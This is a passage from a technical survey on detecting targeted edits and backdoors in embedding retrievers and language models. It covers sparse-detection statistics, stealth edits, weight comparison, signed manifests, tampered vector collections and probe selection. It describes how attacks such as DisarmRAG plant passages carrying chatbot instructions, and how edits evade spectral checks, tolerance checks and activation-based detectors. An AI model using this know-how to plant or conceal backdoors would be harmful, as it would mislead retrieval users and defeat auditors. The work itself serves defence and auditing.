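Some entries are lower than the 3/ε needed for a 95% chance of drawing an affected probe, because the boundary marks only where detection becomes possible. Near the boundary, a real test may need a much larger sample. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations, 100,000 of 10 billion observations were shifted by about 1.5 standard deviations. The theory classes this case as detectable, but the expected signal was 2.29, below the 2.50 that their statistic typically reaches by chance.

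### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test reaches the boundary only if the auditor knows ε and μ. Donoho and Jin proved that a simpler statistic, higher criticism, reaches it without that knowledge. The idea comes from a story in the statistician John Tukey's lecture notes. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, but a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

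Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels at once. The auditor converts each probe's score into a p-value, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest as *p*₍₁₎, *p*₍₂₎ and so on, and computes

$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_{i\le\alpha_0 n}\ \sqrt{n}\,\frac{i/n-p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}},$$

where α₀ is the highest significance level under consideration. For example, chance should give about 10 of 10,000 probes a p-value below 0.001. If 25 fall below it, the excess is 15 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, so that level contributes a value of 4.7.

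The advantage of higher criticism depends on how many probes the edit affects. Donoho and Jin showed that the single largest score is just as good when β is at least 3/4, which for 10,000 probes means ten or fewer affected ones. For an edit that sparse, the auditor loses little by looking only at the probes that moved furthest. Higher criticism is better when between about ten and a hundred probes are affected. Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from all the p-values, fails when fewer than about √*n* probes are affected, and average displacement has the same weakness.

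### Where real displacements break the assumptions

Displacement is a length and ignores direction, which makes small edits harder to detect. Suppose honest drift has a typical length *L* and is Gaussian noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Its squared length then has a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean across texts. An edit that moves a vector by *e* at right angles to the drift adds *e*² to the squared length, so *e* must be about 0.47*L* to stand out by 4.3 standard deviations. Against BF16 rounding, where *L* = 0.0063, that is an edit of 0.003. Against fine-tuning that typically moves vectors by 0.2, it is about 0.09, more than twice the 0.036 that mattered in the planet example.

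Even this is optimistic, because honest training does not move all texts equally. If honest displacements average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same edit of 0.036 raises a typical displacement only from 0.200 to 0.203, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The edit would have to move the vector by about 0.36 to raise the displacement by 4.3 standard deviations.

Honest displacements may also include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Donoho and Jin derived the detection boundary for a family of distributions with heavier tails. By their formula, a single affected probe among 10,000 would have to stand out by about 6.5 standard deviations if the noise followed a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, and by 7.7 for a still heavier-tailed member of the family. Higher criticism also becomes more useful. With ten affected probes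 and Laplace noise, its detection limit is 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 4.9 for a test that uses only the largest score.

The affected probes may also move by different amounts. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes work in which they vary more than the ordinary ones, and this extra spread strongly affects what a test can detect. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2012) derived a detection boundary for sparse mixtures in general and proved that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. The approach therefore doesn't require a normal distribution, although the figure of 4.3 assumes one.

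In practice, the auditor also has to know how displacements are distributed for honest models. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism assumes this distribution is known. To set a threshold that the largest of 10,000 honest scores exceeds only 5% of the time, the auditor has to know the displacement that only about one honest probe in 200,000 exceeds. Estimating it directly takes at least 200,000 displacements from honest models, and preferably several times as many. Assuming a bell curve would require fewer displacements but could produce many false alarms.

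The calculations also treat probes as independent, but embeddings of texts on one subject tend to shift together. Ten large displacements among chemistry queries may therefore be a single effect of legitimate training rather than ten pieces of evidence for an edit.

### How narrow an edit can be

All these figures take ε as given. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved an upper limit on ε for one kind of edit to language models, which changes the response to a single prompt. One layer of the edited model contains a detector unit. Let φ(*p*) be the internal signal for a prompt *p*, scaled to length 1, and τ the signal for the chosen prompt. The unit has almost no effect unless the cosine between φ(*p*) and τ is at least 1 − θ, where θ is a small threshold.

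The limit depends on how widely the signals of ordinary prompts are spread. Sutton and colleagues measure this by the intrinsic dimension of their distribution *D*:

$$n(D,\delta)=-1-\log_2\Pr_{x,y\sim D}\big[\langle x-y,\,y\rangle\ge\delta\big].$$

Here *n* is a dimension, not the probe budget. For points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, *n* equals *d* when δ = 0. For vectors of length 1, the condition in brackets means the cosine between *x* and *y* is at least 1 + δ, so *n* is high when two random prompts rarely have similar signals.

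The theorem states that, for any chosen prompt,

$$\Pr[\text{a random prompt activates the edit}]\le 2^{-\frac12\left(1+n(D,\delta)\right)},\qquad \delta=2\theta(\theta-2).$$

To prove the bound, suppose one random prompt activates the edit with probability *q*. Two independent prompts then both activate it with probability *q*². When both do, their signals must be close to τ and therefore close to each other. In the experiments θ was 0.005, so each signal has a cosine of at least 0.995 with τ, and the two have a cosine of at least 0.98 with each other. Hence *q*² cannot exceed the probability that two random prompts have signals this similar, and *q* cannot exceed the square root of that probability.

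The theorem assumes that the auditor draws prompts independently from *D* and that the detector works exactly as described. The second assumption holds only approximately in Llama and Mamba models, because their layers lack the constant term that would set the threshold.

A companion theorem covers an editor who randomizes the chosen prompt, for instance by adding typing errors to a question. Any fixed test prompt is then unlikely to activate the edit, so a published list of test prompts gives little protection. This matters most when the editor will type the prompt, because an edit meant to mislead ordinary searchers has to respond to the queries they type.

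The guarantee that random prompts rarely activate the edit is weaker than it may seem. Sutton and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 16.7 in a middle layer of the language model GPT-J, using a version of the method that adds a separate block to the model. At that dimension, the upper bound on the activation rate is 0.0022, or about one prompt in 460, so 1,400 random probes could be enough for a 95% chance of activating the edit. Guaranteeing a rate below one in a million would require a dimension of about 39. The experiments could not have confirmed a dimension that high, because 20,000 sample texts give only 200 million pairs, too few to support a bound much below 0.00007.

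The bound is also sensitive to the threshold θ. It rose to about 10% or more in most layers when θ was 0.05 instead of 0.005.

The measured rates were much lower than the guarantee. Sutton and colleagues built detectors for 1,000 edits in each of three models and ran them on a varied collection of texts. None of the 9,710 prompts activated any detector in Llama 3 8B, and none of 8,640 did in GPT-J. In Mamba 1.4B the average rate was 0.000155. At that rate, an auditor would need about 19,000 random probes to have a 95% chance of activating an edit. For any single edit, zero activations in 9,710 prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, so these results do not prove that an edit can activate on as few as one in a million prompts.

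An inactive edit can still leave a trace if it replaces an existing unit, as in one version of the method, because every prompt then loses whatever that unit contributed. In GPT-J, the score on a small set of science questions fell from 48.90% to 48.44%, and it fell by the same amount when Sutton and colleagues removed the unit without adding an edit. An auditor who has the original model and can rule out numerical noise might detect this trace with ordinary probes. The trace would show only that the model had changed, and any legitimate fine-tuning by the same publisher could easily hide it.

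Sutton and colleagues tested only language models, so it is uncertain whether retrievers allow edits this narrow. They contrast their method with earlier ones such as MEMIT, which act linearly and therefore affect the internal signals of every input. The low-rank update in DisarmRAG is also linear, which is consistent with its measurable side effects on benchmarks. But many retrievers have layers much like those in the language models, so an auditor can't assume that every edit will have side effects as broad as those of the published edits.

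Detection also has a theoretical limit that does not depend on the number of probes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can be changed so that no efficient auditor who can query both versions can find an input on which they differ. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that changes to modern image classifiers can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights, if no clean model is available for comparison.

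## The case for comparing weights and verifying provenance

An auditor who has the files of both models can detect an edit without finding a query it affects. Every targeted edit changes some of the stored numbers, and a full comparison of the two files will reveal those changes, however rarely they affect a result. Even the changes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable by querying would appear. On this view, an auditor who has both files should compare them rather than test the models' behavior.

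### Hashes and signed manifests

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated digest. Finding an edit that affects one query in a million may take millions of random queries, but comparing the file's digest with the original's reveals the edit after one pass through the file.

The auditor must get the correct digest from a trustworthy place, because anyone who can replace a model on a download page can also replace the digest posted beside it. A signed manifest solves this problem. The publisher lists the digest of every file and signs the list with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key.

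In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a signed manifest on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Their verifier checks the signature, recomputes every digest and rejects the model if a file is missing, added or altered. It accepted the clean model and rejected a version with 0.019% of the parameters changed, flagging exactly the six altered tensors (blocks of weights).

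The manifest has to cover everything that affects the output. The altered weights in that test lay outside the model's large lookup table, so checking only the table would have missed them. A digest of the weights file would miss changes to the retriever's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, or to the settings that combine the pieces' vectors into one.

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed. As Fogel and colleagues point out, it gives no protection if the model was already malicious when it was signed, or if an intruder controlled the signing key or the build system. It also doesn't cover changes made after the signature is checked.

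A file's digest can also change for trivial reasons, such as conversion to another format. If the conversion copies every number exactly, the auditor can hash each tensor separately instead of the whole file. For a quantized copy, the auditor can quantize the original the same way and compare the results, but only if the publisher names the software version and settings. A match shows that the publisher made no other changes.

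Fine-tuned models are harder to verify because no reference digest exists for the result of honest training. Dai and colleagues count more than 355 fine-tuned versions of BGE-M3 alone. A signature on one of them identifies its publisher and protects it from later tampering, but doesn't show what the training did.

### What subtracting the weights shows

For a declared variant, the auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix. Matrices with a difference of exactly zero need no further attention. For the others, the relative size of the change is

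$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. The singular values of Δ*W* then show how the change is distributed. Each one measures the strength of the change in one direction, and the number of nonzero values is the rank. Rounding in the saved file adds faint noise in every direction, so in practice the auditor counts the values that stand clear of that noise.

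CareAttack would stand out in such a comparison. Liu and colleagues report that it changed 9.44 million of the 595.78 million parameters in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, or 1.58%. All the changed parameters are in one type of matrix in layers 25, 26 and 27, the last three of the model's 28. The LoRA fine-tuning in their comparison affected 88.08 million parameters, or 14.78%, in two types of matrix in every layer.

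The main stage of CareAttack adds at most one direction per target prompt to each matrix, so with 100 targets the change to each matrix has a rank of at most 100, out of a possible 1,024. The correction stage may raise the rank, and Liu and colleagues do not report the final rank.

Edits to language models vary even more in size. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) describes one that changed 22.47 million of the 22.54 million entries in a single matrix, but changed the matrix's relative norm by only 0.54%. Another changed 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion parameters, about 0.0005%. A count of changed weights would make the first edit look large and the second negligible, while a measure of relative size could miss the first. The auditor needs to check both measures, as well as the rank of the change.

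Rank is especially useful when the copy is also quantized. If a 4-bit format has 16 evenly spaced levels covering 2.4 standard deviations on either side of zero, rounding changes a typical weight by about 0.092 standard deviations. The norm of the rounding error is then about 9% of the matrix's norm, which is 17 times the size of an edit with 0.54% of the norm.

But rounding error spreads over all directions, while a rank-one edit lies in just one. If the errors behave like independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the largest singular value of the noise in an *m* × *n* matrix is about

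$$s\,(\sqrt m+\sqrt n).$$

For the matrix with 22.54 million entries (2,048 by 11,008), this comes to 13.8 when the weights have a standard deviation of 1. The edit's single singular value is 0.0054 × √(2,048 × 11,008), or about 25.6, so the edit would stand out clearly even though it accounts for only about 0.3% of the difference's squared size.

Subtracting the weights only works if the auditor has the right original and both files list the neurons in the same order. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged but can make the difference as large as the weights. The auditor would then have to match the neurons before subtracting.

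### DisarmRAG's spectral check

In the one published attempt to find a retriever edit in the weights, Dai and colleagues examined the singular values of the edited matrices rather than subtracting one model's weights from another's. They chose this method because earlier work had found that backdoors in language models could concentrate a matrix's energy in a few directions. They assumed the defender already knew which layers had changed. Their comparison included the original Contriever, the edited copy and Contriever-MS, a benign version fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

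The table gives averages across the edited layers, with standard deviations.

| Statistic | Contriever | Contriever-MS | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value / sum of all | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Energy in the top 4 directions | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Energy in the top 8 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Energy in the top 32 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |

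They also scaled each matrix's singular values to add up to 1, treated them as a probability distribution, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between models. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. The edited model's divergence was 0.0000080 from its own base and 0.0000081 from Contriever-MS. Dai and colleagues conclude that the edit causes no detectable spectral change.

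That conclusion is correct for these statistics, but it doesn't show that the edit is undetectable in the weights. The check also failed to distinguish Contriever from Contriever-MS, which had gone through a full round of further training, so its failure to detect the edit is weak evidence that the edit can't be detected.

The reason is that singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches signals, without recording which signals it stretches or where it sends them. Two matrices can therefore have the same singular values and do very different things. For example, let

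$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'-W=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

*W*′ is *W* with its rows swapped. Both have singular values 2 and 1, so every statistic in the table would be the same for both. Subtracting one from the other still reveals a large change, since the difference has a norm of √10, or 3.16, compared with 2.24 for *W*. The second row of the difference is the first with the signs reversed, so its rank is 1 and the change lies in a single direction.

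A small change, on the other hand, can never alter the spectrum much. If σᵢ and σᵢ′ are the singular values before and after an edit, in order of size, then

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\sigma_i'-\sigma_i)^2}\le\|\Delta W\|_F.$$

If DisarmRAG's edit had 0.54% of the matrix's norm, for instance, it could raise the energy in the top four directions from 0.09 to at most 0.094. The spread between layers is about five times that increase. We should therefore expect similar spectra after a small edit, but a large edit can also produce them.

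The difference matrix Δ*W* would probably have been much more informative. DisarmRAG's update has low rank by design, so a few singular values of Δ*W* should be large and the rest close to zero. Contriever-MS's update should span many more directions if its makers trained all the weights, as is usual. Dai and colleagues do not report either difference, so this is a prediction, but anyone with the three models could test it in minutes.

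### Honest adapters leave similar marks

A low-rank change to the weights is weak evidence of a targeted edit, because legitimate LoRA adapters are also low-rank. Publishers often choose a rank of 8 or 16, so an edit like CareAttack, with up to 100 directions in each matrix, could have a higher rank than a legitimate adapter. The location of the change is also weak evidence. The LoRA run in Liu and colleagues' comparison covered all 28 layers because they configured it that way, and another publisher could have legitimate reasons to adapt only the last three layers.

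Honest training can also hide an edit. In Altaf's instruction training, the strongest direction held an average of 4.2% of an update's energy. At that share, its singular value is about √0.042, or 20%, of the update's norm. A rank-one edit with 0.54% of the original matrix's norm would be stronger than that direction only if the honest update's norm were less than about 2.6% of the original matrix's. If the update were larger, the edit would be one of several strong directions, and the auditor would have no obvious reason to single it out.

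Weights are more useful for checking what a publisher has disclosed. If a model card describes a LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices, a change to any other matrix contradicts the card. CareAttack's changes would fail this check because they are all in another type of matrix. The publisher can also release the adapter as a separate file, so an auditor can add it to the original model and confirm that the sum matches the published one. The audit then only has to cover the adapter, which could still contain a targeted edit.

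Subtracting the weights can also guide a behavioral test, because an auditor who has Δ*W* can calculate how strongly it acts on the internal signals that any text produces in the model.

### Signed collections and their vectors

Even a retriever with verified weights can return planted results if someone has tampered with the passage vectors. Some publishers compute these vectors and distribute them with the text. Embedding 950 passages with BGE-M3 took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, which is a good reason to ship the vectors precomputed.

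Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied signed collections of this kind. A signature covers the text and the vectors and identifies who published them, but it doesn't show that each vector encodes its text. A dishonest publisher, or an intruder in the publishing system, can pair harmless text with a vector that brings it up for the wrong query. Reviewers who read only the text would find nothing wrong. (Both authors work for a company that sells software in this area, but they have released their code and data.)

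The obvious defense is to recompute each vector and accept the supplied one if the two are close enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show that the tolerance determines how many queries remain exposed. For a query *q*, let θ_g be the angle between its vector and that of the correct passage, and θ_c the angle to the nearest wrong passage. The margin is

$$m(q)=\theta_c-\theta_g.$$

If the check accepts vectors up to an angle α from the honest one, an attacker can turn the nearest wrong passage toward the query by α. That passage then ranks above the correct one whenever the margin *m*(*q*) < α. In the planet example, the query is 50.5 degrees from Mars and 60.5 degrees from Jupiter, a margin of 10 degrees. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.99 limits the turn to 8.1 degrees, which keeps Mars first, but requiring only 0.98 allows 11.5 degrees, enough to rank Jupiter above Mars.

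Many real margins are smaller. The median margin was 5.2 degrees on 3,648 questions about Wikipedia passages for which BGE-M3 normally ranks the correct passage first. The table gives the share of these questions that an attacker could redirect by altering one vector.

| Minimum cosine | Allowed angle | Exact question known | Only similar questions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.05% |
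| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 62.2% |

The first row corresponds to the largest difference between honest results on two kinds of processor. Even a minimum cosine of 0.999 permits a displacement of 0.045, which leaves a quarter of the questions exposed. These figures count each question separately, so they don't show that one altered collection could redirect all of those questions at once.

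Compression makes a tolerance check almost useless. Product quantization, a common compression method, replaces each part of a vector with the closest entry in a codebook. It moved some untampered vectors by 23 degrees or more, and a tolerance wide enough to accept all untampered vectors left at least 99.7% of queries exposed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also altered 60 vectors in a compressed index of 57,638 financial documents. All 60 passed the check, and in 15 cases the chosen document ranked first for its target query.

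The simplest remedy is to discard the supplied vectors and recompute them, so that the publisher's vectors have no influence on the results. With a smaller embedding model, this took 73 seconds for 1,745 short texts on the Raspberry Pi, and 106 seconds for the 57,638 documents on a laptop's graphics processor.

Requiring the supplied vectors to exactly equal the recomputed ones would also work, but only if both sides compute identical numbers. None of the setups that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested gave identical results across both batch sizes and processors.

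For compressed collections, the proposed method compares the compressed codes instead. The verifier recomputes and compresses each vector, then checks that the stored codes match. It accepts a neighboring code only where its own value is so close to a rounding boundary that ordinary noise could explain the difference. It then overwrites the stored codes with its own. In the samples tested, this method accepted every honest vector on three hardware platforms and caught all 60 altered ones. Unlike silent replacement, it also alerts the operator to tampering.

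All these checks assume that the embedding model is trustworthy. If the publisher and the verifier compute the vectors with the same edited retriever, the vectors will match, including those for planted passages. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore recommend that the signed manifest also record the model version, the tokenizer and the settings for producing vectors. An operator who uses the original model can check its digest first and then recompute the collection's vectors. For a declared fine-tune, recomputing the vectors confirms only that they came from that model.

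## Whether better-chosen probes can find an edit

When a retriever is declared to be fine-tuned, an auditor can't verify it with a hash and still has to test its behavior. The calculations that make sparse edits look undetectable assume that the auditor draws probes at random from everything users ask. But auditors usually have some idea which questions an edit would target, because someone who edits a retriever for profit or to do harm is more likely to choose questions about payments or drug doses than about the weather.

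### Probing one class of queries

Suppose all the affected texts belong to one class of queries, which makes up a share *w* of the probe distribution. A probe drawn from the whole distribution is affected with probability ε. A probe drawn from the class is affected with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{w},$$

because the same affected texts now sit in a smaller pool. The number of probes needed for a 95% chance of drawing one falls from about 3/ε to about 3*w*/ε.

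For example, 2% of the queries in a search log might be medical and 0.5% might concern payments. If an edit affects one query in 100,000 and all the affected queries are medical, it affects one medical query in 2,000. The auditor then needs about 6,000 medical probes instead of 300,000 general ones. If the affected queries all concern payments, the edit affects one payment query in 500, and about 1,500 payment probes are enough.

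The table shows the chance of drawing at least one affected query in 10,000 probes, assuming the edit has no effect outside its class.

| Probes | Edit in medical queries | Edit in payment queries | Edit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the whole log | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| All medical | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,000 medical, 2,000 payments | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0% |
| 4,000 medical, 1,000 payments, 5,000 from the whole log | 87.1% | 87.1% | 4.9% |

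An auditor who guesses the wrong class finds nothing, however many probes they run. But random sampling would probably have missed an edit this sparse anyway, so the auditor loses little by guessing wrong. General probes are worth keeping for broader edits. If an edit affected one query in 1,000 across all subjects, the 5,000 general probes in the last row would include at least one affected query 99.3% of the time.

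The benefit also depends on having enough distinct queries. A log of a million queries contains about 5,000 on payments. After testing all of them, the auditor has to write new ones, which may differ from what customers type.

### How far an edit spreads beyond its target

The auditor doesn't have to guess the editor's exact wording if the edit also affects paraphrases. Dai and colleagues tested paraphrased questions on DisarmRAG because a search system might reword queries to avoid a planted result. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each target question, and the planted passage still reached the top five for 99.4% of them on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 99.2% on MS MARCO. An auditor who had the planted passage and asked the right question in different words would almost always have found the edit.

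However, all the paraphrases had the same meaning as the original question. Dai and colleagues designed the edit not to affect similar questions with different meanings, and the paraphrase test doesn't measure how well that worked.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, tested inputs further from the target, mainly in the text encoders of image generators. These encoders turn a prompt into vectors that guide the image. In one experiment, an altered encoder made the generator produce black-and-white images whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Chen and Zhu tested 120 prompts that lacked the trigger but asked for a similar style, such as a grayscale photo of a cat. The 120 control prompts had the same subjects but neutral wording, such as a studio photo.

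Drift here is 1 minus the cosine between the clean and altered encoders' vectors. On average, it was 9.43 times as high for prompts near the target as for the controls. For vectors of length 1, drift is half the squared distance between them, so the related prompts had moved about three times as far. The drift ratio was 3.17 for an edit that targeted blurry images and 1.50 for one that targeted dogs.

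Chen and Zhu also tested whether the generated images matched their prompts less well after the edit. They used Welch's *t*-test, which compares two averages without assuming the groups have equal variance. For the black-and-white edit, the match worsened significantly more for related prompts than for controls (*t* = −3.61, *p* < 0.001). For the dog edit, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.83). A third kind of edit, which changed only the vector for one token, had little effect on either group.

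Chen and Zhu point out that earlier evaluations found almost no damage because few of the prompts were close to the target. But they knew the target when they chose their own prompts. An auditor who doesn't know it has to repeat the comparison for every plausible topic and adjust for the extra chances of a false alarm. Their black-and-white result has a *p*-value of about 0.0004. It would still be significant at the 5% level after a standard correction for 100 topics, which requires a *p*-value below 0.0005, but not for 500, which requires one below 0.0001.

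The texts whose embeddings change most may also be about subjects related to the edit's target rather than the target itself. In an altered image encoder whose target was lorikeets, the embeddings of pictures of other birds changed slightly more than those of lorikeets.

Some edits may have almost no such neighborhood. The selectivity theorem of Sutton and colleagues covers single-prompt edits, which a paraphrase might not activate. An edit that narrow would also miss most of the public, who word their questions differently. Short queries such as a company's name are an exception, because many people type them identically. But the auditor can easily list the most popular of these from a query log and test them all.

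### Queries, passages and scores

Even the right query may reveal little if the auditor looks only at query vectors. DisarmRAG leaves the vectors of the target query and similar queries almost unchanged and moves the planted passage's vector toward them. According to Dai and colleagues, restricting changes to the query vectors is essential to keeping ordinary search results intact. Without this restriction, Recall@100 on Natural Questions fell by 67.2 points from 77.3, compared with 1.1 points with it.

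An edit that raises the cosine between a query and an unrelated passage from 0.3 to 0.9 must reduce the distance between them from 1.18 to 0.45. If the query stays still, the passage must move at least 0.73, over 100 times the drift that BF16 rounding causes. An auditor who has the passage can detect this movement without knowing the query. Scoring the passage against many queries under both models can then show which query the editor chose, since that query's score should have risen most.

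The operator of a search system has an advantage because its collection is finite. It can embed every passage with both models and find any that moved, so the 3/ε rule doesn't apply. An auditor who checks a model before deployment may never see the planted passage, which might appear later on a website that the operator indexes. The operator can catch such a passage by embedding each new one with both models as it arrives, which takes roughly twice the usual compute.

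An auditor without the collection can still choose the types of passage an attacker is likely to plant. DisarmRAG plants instructions to a chatbot, which are rare in ordinary documents, so a few hundred such instructions could be better probes than thousands of encyclopedia articles. This works only if the edit also moves instructions with similar wording. It may not, because Dai and colleagues designed their edit to keep similar harmless instructions from moving closer to the target query.

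Comparing query-passage scores can reveal edits that are hard to detect from the query vectors or the passage vectors alone. Suppose that honest fine-tuning has moved every vector by about 0.2 in a random direction in 768 dimensions, and that an edit moves one query and one passage each a further 0.07 toward the other. Each of these two vectors has then moved 0.212 in total, which is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and about one unaffected text in 120 moves that far by chance. The random movement changes a typical score by only about 0.01, because most of it is at right angles to the other vector. The edit raises the score of its own pair by about 0.13, or 13 standard deviations.

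Real fine-tuning doesn't move vectors evenly in all directions, so the true advantage is probably smaller. But comparing scores takes little compute once the vectors exist. With 1,000 queries and 10,000 passages, the auditor needs 11,000 embeddings from each model and gets 10 million scores per model. The affected query and passage must both be among the texts embedded.

### Searching for disagreement

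An auditor who has both models can search a large pool of texts for those on which the models differ most. Several methods find groups of such texts. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) subtracts one model's table of similarities from the other's and uses the main patterns in the difference (its eigenvectors) to find groups that only one model places together. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) clusters pairs of inputs that are close in one model and far apart in the other.

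Wu, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *KODA*, turn the search into an optimization problem. Let *K_g* be the suspect model's table of similarities and *K_f* the reference model's. KODA looks for a list of weights *x*, one for each text, that solves

$$\max_{\|x\|=1}\ x^\top K_g\,x\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^\top K_f\,x\le c.$$

The first expression is large when the heavily weighted texts are close together in the suspect model, and the constraint requires them to be only loosely related in the reference model. These texts therefore form a group that exists only in the suspect model. Wu and colleagues tested the method on models that embed images and text, using a fixed set of inputs. None of these three methods can find an affected text that is missing from the auditor's pool.

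These methods are better at finding groups than single pairs. Suppose that honest changes add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every similarity among 10,000 texts. The strongest pattern in the noise has an eigenvalue, or strength, of about 2 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 2. If an edit moves *m* texts with pairwise cosines of 0.3 to a single point, it adds a pattern with strength 0.7(*m* − 1). Five texts give 2.8, which is above the noise, but a query and one planted passage give only 0.7. Sorting the individual changes works better for a single pair, because a change of 0.7 is 70 times the noise's standard deviation.

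Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove ordinary differences between a suspect model and a clean one before searching for hidden behavior. They train the clean language model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts, then measure where the two models still disagree. The clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior, but the training prompts give it no examples of the hidden behavior.

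They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect had a hidden behavior that appeared only when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter differed from the average by 6.06 standard deviations, and prompts about an obsession with a fictional franchise in general differed by 2.74. An auditor could have worked out the trigger from these two groups without testing it.

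The pool made this easier, because Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They expect the method to help little in finding triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, which no other prompts are close to in meaning. In another test, they trained the suspect model to stay close to the clean model on both ordinary and near-trigger prompts. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th, but the hidden behavior then appeared in only 13% of the cases where it should have.

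Retrievers would be a good next test for this method, since their output vectors are already available for comparison. The main drawback is that the method requires a training run for each suspect model.

Searching ordinary text can't find an edit that has no detectable effect on how the model handles that text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared a small language model with copies trained to have hidden behaviors. Two methods that compared activations or output probabilities on ordinary text worked well at first, but they lost most of their ability to identify the hidden behavior when training also penalized the copies for showing signs of it on ordinary prompts.

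The weights still helped identify what to test. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it activated the directions that training had changed. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behavior didn't dominate the training data. It ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so an auditor would still have to probe the model with the top tokens and see how it responds.

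An automated search could also generate probes by altering a text step by step to increase the disagreement. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that such searches in language models never recovered an unknown trigger from a random start, because small changes to the text gave almost no indication of which direction to search.

Once a search produces a suspicious query, the auditor can check what the edit depends on. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) proposes varying an input along the suspected dimension and comparing the effect with that of unrelated variations. This follows emissions testing after the Volkswagen scandal, when regulators began to compare cars in the laboratory with the same cars on the road. For a query about a drug dose, the auditor could change the drug's name while keeping the rest of the sentence, then change the sentence while keeping the name. If only changing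 the name removes the displacement, the edit probably depends on the drug.

### What retriever fingerprinting shows

Sometimes the auditor can see only a search system's results. In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) studied how well a person in this position can identify the retriever, using systems built on 53 retrievers. The person had 19 candidates to compare and had to answer "none of these" for the other 34.

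The choice of queries made a large difference when the system returned its results in no particular order. Twenty queries on unrelated subjects gave the right answer for at most 58% of the retrievers, which is worse than the 64% from always answering "none of these". Twenty queries about Harry Potter gave the right answer about 95% of the time when the system showed at least five results. Queries on a single topic share many passages that fit almost equally well, so small differences between models change which ones appear.

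Garra and colleagues also optimized queries so that one retriever would return an unrelated passage and other retrievers would not. When the system showed three results, these queries correctly identified 94.3% of the retrievers, compared with 69.8% for the Harry Potter queries. But this method required 400 queries instead of 20, and its advantage disappeared when the system showed ten or more results. When the system revealed the order of its results, even the unrelated queries identified every retriever from the top two results.

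Targeted edits are harder to detect. Testing with the optimized queries misidentified one retriever, nomic-v1, as its close relative nomic-v1.5, and a copy with a single edited query is probably much closer to its original than these two releases are to each other. Optimized queries also rely on differences throughout the two models. A sparse edit creates few of these, so the optimization would have to find the edit itself.

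Near-ties can help detect that a model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a language model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the weights can break such a tie, and monitoring these prompts cost about one-thirtieth as much as earlier tests that used only the model's answers. Saturn and Jupiter, only 0.0041 apart in the planet example, could serve the same purpose for a retriever. But such a test responds to almost any change in the weights, so it doesn't show what an editor targeted.

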